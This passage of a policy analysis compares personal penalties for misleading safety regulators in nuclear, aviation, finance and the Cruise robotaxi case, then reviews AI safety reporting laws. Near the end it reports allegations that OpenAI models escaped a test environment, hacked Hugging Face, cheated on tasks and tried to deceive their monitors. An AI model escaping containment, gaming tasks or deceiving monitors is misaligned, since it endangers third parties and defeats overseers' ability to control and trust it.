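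His supervisor, a managing counsel who reviewed the first draft, is a more difficult case. After the NHTSA call, he had written that the video cut out before the car moved again, so he knew the missing fact and knew that NHTSA had not yet seen it. But he seems to have believed that the form was only meant to notify the agency of a crash, and he expected the video to supply the rest. The words "post-crash details" make that belief hard to defend, but he may have sincerely misread the form.

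Later in October he drafted an answer for a staff meeting, stating that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video before filing the report, but Cruise did not use it. A prosecutor could attack his credibility by contrasting this draft with his earlier message. His lawyer would reply that NHTSA did have the full video before it had the report. Under a rule like the NRC's, either side could easily win. Sending the video first would also help him under the recklessness test from Staley's case.

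The engineer knew about the dragging before almost anyone else, yet he presented the video at four meetings that day without mentioning it himself. Some colleagues recalled him telling NHTSA that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but officials who had missed the end of the video could have concluded that the car had stayed still. His silence was a misjudgement if he thought they had seen the whole video, and closer to recklessness if he realised they had not.

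The UK's rules for senior managers would put more pressure on someone higher up, Cruise's chief legal officer. He said he attended the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging and learned of it around noon. Under the UK disclosure rule, a regulator could ask why he did not then make sure the DMV knew.

### Penalties for the company, departures for the staff

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then paused all its driverless operations.

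The Public Utilities Commission opened a case over the same omission. In January 2024, Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the case, in which it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024).

NHTSA said it had discovered the omission by watching the video. Its settlement with Cruise, signed that September, required the company to pay $1.5 million and report regularly on its operations for at least two years. NHTSA also agreed to give up any chance it had of seeking civil penalties from Cruise's current and former directors, officers and employees over the crash reports. That release takes effect once Cruise has paid and the settlement order has expired. The order's basic term was due to end in September 2026.

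In November 2024 the Justice Department charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted the charge, agreed to pay $500,000 and must run a compliance programme, according to the department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. By the time it was charged, the company had resumed supervised driving in Phoenix and Dallas, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

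Cruise's admission of intent is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. This may partly be because an intent to "influence" an investigation is broader than an intent to deceive. Cruise may also have had commercial reasons to settle, as Boeing did, and its admission would not have bound an employee.

A federal investigator said that the agreement held Cruise "and its employees accountable", but the company was the only defendant. The employees' penalty was losing their jobs. SFist (2024) reported that Vogt resigned, and Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among people directly or indirectly involved in the briefings. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for ensuring that the employees it identified as responsible no longer worked there. Cruise also cut 24% of its workforce that December, so leaving the company at that time is poor evidence of fault.

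### Whether a personal rule would have helped

The NRC's original argument for a personal rule applies here too, because the people who left Cruise could do the same work at another robotaxi company. NHTSA and the DMV also had no say in which employees Cruise held responsible. In some industries, US authorities can pursue an individual for staying silent. The chief engineer of the container ship *Dali*, for example, admitted failing to tell the Coast Guard about dangerous conditions on board, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Completes Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Dali’s Chief Engineer*.

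GM's history is weak evidence that corporate penalties don't work. In 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million after failing to disclose a deadly defect to its regulator, as the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* records. Eight years later its subsidiary Cruise left a dangerous fault out of a crash report. But Cruise largely ran itself at the time, and GM took close control only afterwards, according to Fortune. When GM did get involved in the crash reports, it pushed for full disclosure. Perhaps the earlier penalty had made GM more careful about disclosure than its subsidiary was.

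The suspension was also a much stronger deterrent than the fines. It stopped Cruise's driverless business in California and, unlike most of the costs at Davis-Besse and Boeing, was partly a response to the omission itself.

A personal accountability rule could easily have led to punishing the wrong person. The engineer was the most visible target because he knew about the dragging and spoke to the regulators, but he had also alerted his colleagues in the middle of the night. Quinn Emanuel thought that senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have led the disclosure. Punishing the engineer alone would discourage other engineers from posting such discoveries in the company chat.

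It might also discourage early briefings. Cruise offered to brief NHTSA at 7:25 a.m., before any report was due. If a clumsy remark on a hurried call could end a career, company lawyers would tell staff to say nothing until the written report was ready. Reserving the harshest personal sanctions for written reports, where staff have a form to follow and time to check their answers, could limit this harm.

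Dan Luu, a blogger, argued that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned was normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. If he is right, it would have been unfair to single out Cruise's staff under a standard nobody had explained to them, but staff at other companies are also likely to make the same mistake until someone enforces a stricter standard.

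Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every crash report. That would address the failure at Cruise more directly than a ban on deliberate lies, especially if the approvers had to certify that the report covered everything the car did until its final stop. They could have checked that on 3 October by watching 45 seconds of video.

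## How the rules compare and whether they change behaviour

The NRC, the FAA and the British and American bank regulators can all stop a person who misleads them from doing regulated work. Their rules differ most in what the person must have known and how soon the sanction can start. Cruise is not in the table because no authority used a comparable rule against its staff.

| | US nuclear | US aviation | UK finance | US banking |
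|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Staff of licence holders and applicants, and their contractors and suppliers | People subject to FAA certification rules, but only certificate holders can lose a certificate | Anyone working in regulated finance (bans); most staff of regulated firms (conduct rules) | Directors, staff, controlling shareholders and contractors of banks |
| State of mind | Actual knowledge | Actual knowledge | Recklessness can justify a ban; carelessness can break some conduct rules | Dishonesty, or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety |
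| Who decides | NRC staff, then a hearing board and the Commission | FAA, then the NTSB | FCA or PRA, then the Upper Tribunal | The agency's head, after a hearing before an administrative judge |
| Can it start before a hearing? | Yes | Yes, in an emergency; the NTSB must then rule within 60 days | No, if the person goes to the Tribunal | A temporary suspension can |
| Scope and length | NRC-licensed work; normally up to five years | Any FAA certificate; usually at least a year | Some or all regulated work; often no end date | All insured banks and several other kinds of institution; no end date |
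| Way back | The ban expires, or the person satisfies the NRC | Apply for a new certificate | Ask the regulator to vary or revoke the ban | Written consent from the agencies concerned |

Only the US banking rule also requires an effect, such as a loss to the bank.

### What recurs

Investigators in all four systems struggle to prove what somebody knew. The NRC's Office of Investigations substantiated wilfulness in 9 cases in 2024 and did not substantiate it in another 41. These cases covered every kind of misconduct, and many of the people in the 41 were presumably innocent, so the figures don't show how many people lied without being found to have done so. They do suggest that employees under investigation usually avoid a finding of deliberate misconduct. British regulators reduce the difficulty by counting recklessness as well as knowledge, and the FAA does so by asking pilots about their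 own lives.

Sanctions also tend not to reach a company's top executives. The most senior person the NRC barred over Davis-Besse was a technical services director, and the only person prosecutors charged over what Boeing told the FAA was a technical pilot. In a large company, the people who handle a weld or a piece of software know its faults, but some of those faults are left out each time the information is summarised for more senior managers. A rule that requires proof of knowledge is therefore most likely to reach middle-ranking staff who know the details and also write to the regulator. Jes Staley of Barclays was a chief executive, but his case concerned his own friendship, so he knew the facts first-hand. The OCC did ban the chief executive of Wells Fargo, but under a law that covers bad management as well as lies.

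The threat of losing a licence can deter only people who hold one. *Falsification rulemaking*, a guide to the FAA's new rule by the pilots' association AOPA, gives the example of a woman who falsifies her medical application and also runs a flight school. She could lose the school's certificate as well as her own. An engineer who sends the FAA false test data for an airliner may have no comparable certificate to lose.

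The four systems also divide the work of enforcing a ban differently. Under *Prohibition orders*, the part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 that creates the British bans, a person who does barred work commits a criminal offence, and a regulated firm must take reasonable care not to give such work to a barred person. The NRC relies more on barred people to tell their employers about the ban, as its order against Joseph Shea required.

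Some NRC bans last longer than their stated term. NRC's *In the Matter of James Chaisson* barred Chaisson for at least three years because he had not completed steps required by a 2012 order. After that, the ban continues until he can reassure the NRC that he will use radioactive materials safely. This makes sense if the ban is meant to protect people, but it means he can't know when he will be able to return to work.

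### Certainty against severity

Criminologists have found stronger evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. Daniel Nagin (2013) reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that making long prison sentences longer does little to deter crime. Most of the studies concern street crime, however, and the size of a penalty, such as a five-year ban, may matter more to an engineer with a career to protect.

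There is less research on companies, but it doesn't favour severity either. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. They found weak evidence for punishment alone and more convincing evidence for combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties. The studies varied widely in quality and in the offences they covered, so the pooled result is a poor guide to the effect of any one rule.

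The chance of getting caught for a false report is probably low, even under close scrutiny. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at large American companies normally come to light. They compared the frauds found at former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, with those found at other companies. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Listed companies also have analysts and short sellers looking for errors, whereas nobody makes money by betting that a weld report is wrong.

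If the weld engineer faces a 2% chance of a five-year ban, the expected loss is a tenth of a year's work, or about five weeks. A 20% chance of a six-month ban produces the same expected loss, but it should deter more people if the deterrence research carries over. The shorter ban would also do less damage when the regulator gets a case wrong, as the NRC may have done with David Geisen. Raising the chance to 20% would be difficult, because it would mean checking many more reports against the pipes themselves.

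The NRC has considered shorter bans for a different reason. ExchangeMonitor (2014) reported that the agency asked for comments on bans of less than a year. The NRC noted that a ban of a year or more can significantly affect someone's livelihood, and that its effect is very different from that of a notice of violation. An agency that can only choose between these two penalties will probably issue many notices. In 2024, 13 of the 14 more serious actions the NRC took against individuals were notices.

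Fines on companies have not made up for this recently. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC proposed 12 fines in 2025, totalling $203,400, and only two involved deliberate misconduct or careless disregard. The NRC proposed none against a reactor operator in either 2024 or 2025. The lack of reactor fines could mean either that reactor staff rarely lie or that the NRC rarely finds out.

A cheaper idea is to make people sign a promise that a report is true. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top before starting than if they signed at the bottom. The same researchers found no such effect when they repeated the work with a larger sample in 2020. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after other researchers found that the data in one of its experiments were fabricated.

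The finding was about where people sign, so its failure does not show that signatures are useless. But the FAA has found that signatures don't always stop people from lying. When a commenter argued that some medical forms didn't need a falsification rule because pilots signed an affirmation, the agency replied that it had dealt for years with people who falsified a similar certification.

### The UK regulator's own evaluation

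The PRA based its December 2020 *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* mainly on surveys and interviews with the firms it supervises, their senior managers and its own staff. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour.

The firms' answers are weak evidence that conduct improved. People tend to speak well of their own conduct, and the firms were answering a regulator that approves their executives, so a bank that reported no improvement would have invited questions. The PRA also did not measure conduct directly, for example by checking whether what banks told it had become more accurate.

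The FCA was less positive a year earlier, when it reviewed how banks were applying the regime. Many banks could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Traders who have never been told what "open and cooperative" means in their job are unlikely to behave differently because of it. Still, the managers may well be right that they now keep better records and know more clearly who is responsible for what. These are real changes, and people can report them more reliably than their own honesty.

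Researchers could have done a better study by comparing banks with most other financial firms, which came under the regime more than three years later. They could perhaps have counted how often firms in each group had to correct information they had given the regulator. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

### South Korea's law on fatal accidents

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022. If a worker dies because the company lacked proper safety arrangements, the responsible executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). This applies even to executives who did not work with the equipment involved and may not have known it existed.

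For its first two years, the law applied only to workplaces with at least 50 employees and to larger construction projects, so smaller workplaces and projects provide a rough comparison. The table shows the labour ministry's counts of deaths in the accidents it investigated.

| Year | Larger workplaces (covered from 2022) | Smaller workplaces (mostly covered from 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 |
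| 2022 | 256 | 388 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 |

Between 2021 and 2023, deaths fell by 2% where the law applied and by 19% where it did not. If the threat of prison had made executives much more careful, deaths would more likely have fallen further where the law applied. The comparison is crude, because the counts are not adjusted for the number of people at work, and a slump in construction may have reduced the workforce on small building sites faster than on large ones. The law may still have had a modest benefit, but these figures make a large one hard to believe.

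The threat of punishment was also less certain than it looked. A 2025 review by the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, found that almost three-quarters of the cases opened under the law were still under investigation. Courts had suspended most of the prison sentences. Going by deterrence research, executives who saw that punishment was slow and seldom meant prison would probably not be deterred.

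Even if South Korea's law clearly succeeded, it would be an imperfect precedent for safety reports, because it punishes failures of safety, not misreporting. The threat of prison over an accident gives an executive a reason to hide how it happened, while a penalty for misleading the investigator encourages honesty.

### Whether employers already exclude offenders

A ban adds little if no employer would hire the person anyway, which is close to true for senior managers who misstate company accounts. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom US authorities had identified as responsible in enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of these had been fired. Of the 2,206, 28% faced criminal charges.

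The 93% figure covers people the authorities had already caught and named, and some of them would have left within that period anyway. To account for such departures, Hemang Desai, Chris Hogan and Michael Wilkins (2006) compared companies that had to restate their earnings with similar companies that had not. Within two years, 60% of the restating companies lost at least one top manager, against 35% of the others. The gap of 25 percentage points is still large, but it is a more cautious estimate than 93% of how misreporting itself affects top managers' jobs.

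Outcomes are quite different for less prominent people. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used public records on about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulatory penalty. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

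Around seven in ten advisers who had committed misconduct were still advising people a year later, either at the same firm or at a new one. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Firms that already employed more people with records tended to hire them more readily. This happened even though anyone could look up an adviser's history online.

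The best available evidence for banning offenders, rather than only publicising their misconduct, comes from finance. The NRC assumed in 1990 that employers hired offenders because they didn't know about them, and that was surely true of some. But financial firms could find out about advisers' misconduct and hired them anyway, presumably because an adviser with a blemished record still brings in clients. Nuclear employers might likewise hire an offender who is known for getting reactors restarted on schedule.

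The comparison has limits, since most of the advisers' misconduct was against customers and did not involve deceiving a regulator. Managers at a nuclear plant also have more reason to worry about hiring someone their regulator distrusts. They might not find out about a past notice of violation, though, because the NRC normally removes it from its public list of individual actions after a year. A ban stays on the list for as long as it is in force.

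People can also get around bans that cover only part of an industry. Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson (2022) studied advisers, some with records of serious misconduct, who left the main US regime for stockbrokers and kept working in finance under other regulators. They called this regulatory arbitrage. American bank bans also apply to credit unions, which closes one such route.

### Fear of punishment and reports of error

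The most serious objection to punishing individuals is that people who fear punishment report fewer of their own mistakes, so the regulator knows less about safety. Some evidence supports this.

Amy Edmondson (1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units and found that the best-run teams had the highest recorded rates, the opposite of what she had expected. An observer who didn't know these results then studied the units, and Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led ones were more willing to talk about errors, while staff elsewhere kept quiet for fear of blame. The sample was very small, and the differences might have had other causes. But her study is a reason not to judge a rule by how many errors people report after it comes in, because a harsh rule can reduce reports without reducing errors.

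Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment and press exposure if they reported their own errors. A new law made reports compulsory and confidential, and protected controllers from penalties for what they reported. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

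The rise is far too large to be chance, but reduced fear may not explain all of it. The law also made it an offence not to report, and Naviair's managers campaigned for people to use the system. Many of the new reports must have concerned events that people previously thought too small to mention. Still, the old figure of 15 is hard to accept as an honest count of the mistakes in a whole country's airspace.

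The FAA started a similar scheme in the United States in 1975, but pilots had an obvious reason not to confide in an agency that could suspend them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from reports before sharing them, and has received more than two million reports. That total is a poor measure of how common any problem is, because people choose what to report, and one reason they report is that it can spare them a penalty.

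### Where protection for mistakes ends

Both schemes exclude deliberate acts. The Danish law protected a controller who reported within 72 hours, unless the case involved an accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. In the American scheme, the FAA still records a violation it learns about from another source, but waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate", did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not follow another violation in the previous five years.

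In principle, a regulator can protect mistakes and punish lies at the same time. Suppose the technician in the weld example forgets ten welds and reports this the next day. A scheme like these would protect the technician, but not the engineer who learned about the ten welds and wrote that the inspection was complete, because it covers reported errors and not false reports about them. The Danish law also punished controllers who failed to report their mistakes, so a controller who hid a mistake was worse off than one who admitted it.

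The line between mistakes that reporting protects and those it doesn't is less clear in practice. In 1979 a Western Airlines captain landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming by mistake and reported it to NASA. An appeals court held in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982) that his licence could still be suspended, because his conduct had been reckless and therefore not inadvertent. That may be a sensible reading of the rule, but it means that a pilot deciding whether to report has to guess how a court will later describe the mistake, which is harder to do well when frightened.

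Prosecutors can also ignore the line. The Dutch authorities prosecuted air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol, in which a vehicle towing an aircraft crossed a runway while an airliner was taking off. Nobody accused the controllers of acting on purpose. According to the controllers, incident reports then fell by about half. They were not neutral, but such a fall is what one would expect if staff had believed they could safely report honest mistakes and then saw colleagues prosecuted for one.

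Discipline by employers can also disrupt safety reporting. In 2008 a joint reporting scheme at American Airlines lapsed because the company and its pilots' union could not agree on how far it should shield pilots from discipline. Excluding deliberate acts from protection did not settle the dispute, because someone still had to decide which acts were deliberate.

A harder case is the person who reports a real danger but has also done something dishonest, as Andrew Siemaszko did at Davis-Besse if his account is right. The NRC has added guidance on such people to its enforcement manual. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) notes that the Commission has also clarified the criteria for deciding their sanctions. Published criteria help because an employee with something to hide can at least estimate the sanction they would risk by speaking up.

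None of this research concerns rules limited to deliberate lies. Industry groups warned that the FAA's draft rule would discourage voluntary reports, but they were objecting to its ban on honest errors, which the FAA dropped from the final rule. A rule that bans only deliberate lies should frighten honest staff much less, though how much less depends on whether they trust the regulator to tell lies from mistakes. The Dutch and American cases suggest that this trust is easy to lose.

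### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to have measured whether the threat of debarment makes people report more truthfully to a safety regulator. The NRC has been able to bar unlicensed staff since 1991, but neither its annual reports nor the court cases show how many misleading reports people send.

The closest parallel may be in science. If researchers falsify results, the US Office of Research Integrity can seek to bar them from federal funding, usually for a few years. Kyle Galbraith (2017) traced 284 researchers whom the office had sanctioned and found that nearly half later published again. This suggests that many offenders return to their profession, but it doesn't show whether the threat of sanctions deterred others who were tempted to invent data.

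Bans are so rare that researchers could learn little from counting them before and after a new rule. The count would also rise if inspectors looked harder, even if people were lying less. A regulator could instead re-inspect a random sample of what companies report. If it sent a second camera down 200 pipes every year and compared the results with the letters, it would learn how often the letters were wrong, and a change in that rate after a new rule would be some evidence of the rule's effect.

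The FAA could now test whether a personal penalty makes safety reports more accurate. Its new falsification rule covers parts of the regulations that had no such rule before, while people working under parts that already had one have faced similar penalties for years. If audits found that records improved under the newly covered parts and stayed the same elsewhere, that would be the first decent evidence that the penalty has this effect. The FAA would need audits from before the rule took effect, and it is not clear that it has them.

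## Who answers for misleading AI safety reports under present law

Since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from large AI developers that make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. New York and Illinois will have similar powers from 1 January 2027, and the European Commission can already fine developers that give it misleading information. None of these laws penalises the employee who wrote or approved the statement, or allows anyone to bar that person from the industry. The employee may still have broken an older law, such as the federal law against making false statements.

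### What developers must report in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million, counting its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

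The law concerns catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.

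A large developer has to produce:

- a published framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and which it must then follow;
- a public report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- a confidential summary for California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company;
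- a report to the same office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident".

The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Outside researchers can test a released model and compare the results with the published report, but they cannot check an internal-use summary because they have access to neither the summary nor the model.

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amended text requires much the same documents as California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Developers must send them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and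 insurance regulator, and have 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the annual audits start in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audit covers every requirement in the section of the law that bans misleading statements, so the auditor should be checking whether the company's claims are true. If people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty, the audits may do more for honest reporting than the fines.

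### Misleading statements and the good-faith exception

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer runs 50 tests to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ten tests crash before they finish, and the model fails the other 40. The company then reports, "Our tests found no dangerous biological capability." Like the weld letter, this statement is literally true but incomplete.

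All three states forbid frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. They also forbid large developers to make such a statement about whether they follow their own frameworks. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a company could not defend itself by arguing that its statement was literally true, as Patrick Thompson did over his bank loans. The ban also applies outside official filings, so a blog post or an interview could break it.

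All three laws contain the same exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. If the manager who wrote it honestly believed that all 50 tests had finished, but never asked, the statement was made in good faith and may still have been unreasonable. A company can therefore be liable for carelessness. This standard is more lenient than the NRC's no-fault accuracy rule for nuclear companies, but stricter than its deliberate-misconduct rule for individuals.

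New York's original wording banned "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in documents produced under the act, according to a National Law Review summary. The amendment dropped the knowledge requirement, which makes a violation easier for the attorney general to prove, and extended the ban beyond those documents. But it also dropped the word "omissions". A half-truth about the biology tests is still misleading, but if the company said nothing at all about biology, the attorney general would probably have to argue that the report was not a "compliant document" because it lacked a summary the act requires.

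California's legislators softened their bill in a similar way. They added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It is now $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. A developer that counts as large takes in more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the fine for a first violation is always less than an average day's revenue.

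The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty sections cover only large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that lied about its biology tests would break the law in all three states, but none of the three acts provides a fine for it. It is hard to see why legislators would want to exempt small companies from penalties for lying, even if they meant to spare them the paperwork.

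### The European Union's larger fines

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers whose models have "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

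The Commission can also demand information from a provider, and Article 101 lets it fine one that intentionally or negligently replies with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This wording covers the weld letter more plainly than any of the American laws, because it explicitly includes incomplete answers. The Act has no separate good-faith exception, but the requirement of intent or negligence has nearly the same effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

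| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Misleading statements covered | Any material one about catastrophic risk or its management | As in California | As in California | Replies to the Commission's requests |
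| When a wrong statement is excused | Good faith, and reasonable | As in California | As in California | Neither intentional nor negligent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
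| Penalty for employees in the law itself | None | None | None | None |

### The individuals these laws do mention

The New York and Illinois laws probably don't cover the engineer who starts a training run, because the engineer is acting for the company and the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. There is a weak argument that they do, since both states define a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, and "person" includes an individual.

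Both states also require large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their owners, their addresses and three named contacts. A false statement in this filing can cost $1,000 for each day it goes uncorrected, which sensibly encourages prompt correction. But the filing contains little about safety, and the main contact is responsible only for "receiving inquiries". A senior manager at a British bank must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, whereas the contact could pass every question to a colleague and forward the reply.

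The Illinois act requires the lead auditor to sign a certificate of the audit's results. Nobody at the developer has to sign anything comparable, and the act contains no penalty for an auditor who signs a false certificate.

The state laws give employees more attention as whistleblowers. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against staff who work on critical safety risks and report, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law. In California, once such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's original act also protected whistleblowers, but the amended text does not. An evaluator in California who tells the attorney general about the ten crashed tests is therefore well protected. SB 53 does not penalize the manager who left those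 tests out of the safety report, though the company might.

### Older laws that reach an employee

The manager faces greater legal risk if the misleading report goes to a federal agency, because the general false-statements offence, 18 U.S.C. 1001, could then apply, even if the company approached the agency voluntarily. The offence would cover an employee who knowingly gave false test results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. It would not normally cover false results given only to California's Office of Emergency Services.

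States have their own criminal laws, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves other legal duties in place. New York's offence of offering a false instrument for filing applies to anyone who presents a document to a public office for filing, knowing that it contains false information. It is normally a misdemeanour, punishable by up to 364 days in jail, but becomes a felony if the person meant to defraud the state. An employee who knowingly filed a false incident report with the new AI office could face this charge. A report that was misleading but literally true would be much harder to prosecute.

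Securities law protects investors, and it can hold individuals liable for knowingly or recklessly misleading them when a company sells shares, even if the company is private. A founder who raises money by falsely claiming that a model passed all its safety tests could be personally liable. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, settled a case that accused him of misleading investors. A court can also bar someone who misleads investors from serving as an officer or director of a public company, but a barred founder could still run a private AI laboratory. And investors might not care about ten crashed biology tests, even if a safety regulator would.

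The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to a personal reporting duty in the technology sector. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. A company that knowingly or recklessly supplies materially false information in reply commits a crime, and so does the named manager if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The more serious information offences under the Act carry up to two years in prison.

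The manager need not have known that the answer was false. In the biology example, Ofcom would ask what the manager did to check that all the tests had finished, and a company could not protect its executives by keeping them away from the details. The Act mainly covers social networks and search services. It also covers some chatbots, but not model development, so Ofcom could not use it to ask most of the questions that SB 53 covers.

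### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, the dispute is about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. The framework calls for rating each new model's risk from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

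The Midas Project found no such levels in the documents OpenAI published with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that companies may choose their own rules under SB 53 but must then follow them.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under an older internal system, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes this framework as the basis of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices line up with the regulations. Under the framework, Astra had reached "critical", the highest cyber level, so OpenAI does not seem to have hidden that danger. Its defence is weaker on loss of control. The Midas Project says the framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so a reader of the Astra documents could not have worked out the missing level from the levels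 OpenAI published.

If the group is right, OpenAI failed to follow its framework, which is a separate violation from making a misleading statement but carries the same maximum penalty. OpenAI would have misreported only if it also claimed, without a reasonable basis, to have followed the framework. The good-faith exception would probably cover a sincere disagreement about how two policies fit together. California appears not to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from OpenAI or any other developer.

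### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

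Most of the case is about unsafe testing, but part of it concerns what OpenAI told people. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI made "misleading statements to consumers and the public". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta contrasts the company's safety promises with models that, he alleges, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

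The state's two claims are public nuisance and breach of the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, the two named defendants would together pay about $400,000. A court could also count violations another way, for example by the number of people a statement misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company far more than the penalties.

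The named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state also listed 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants it may identify later. California lawyers routinely add these, so they are weak evidence that Bonta intends to pursue individuals. But the state could use one to add a person who took part in a deceptive statement, since the Unfair Competition Law applies to people as well as companies.

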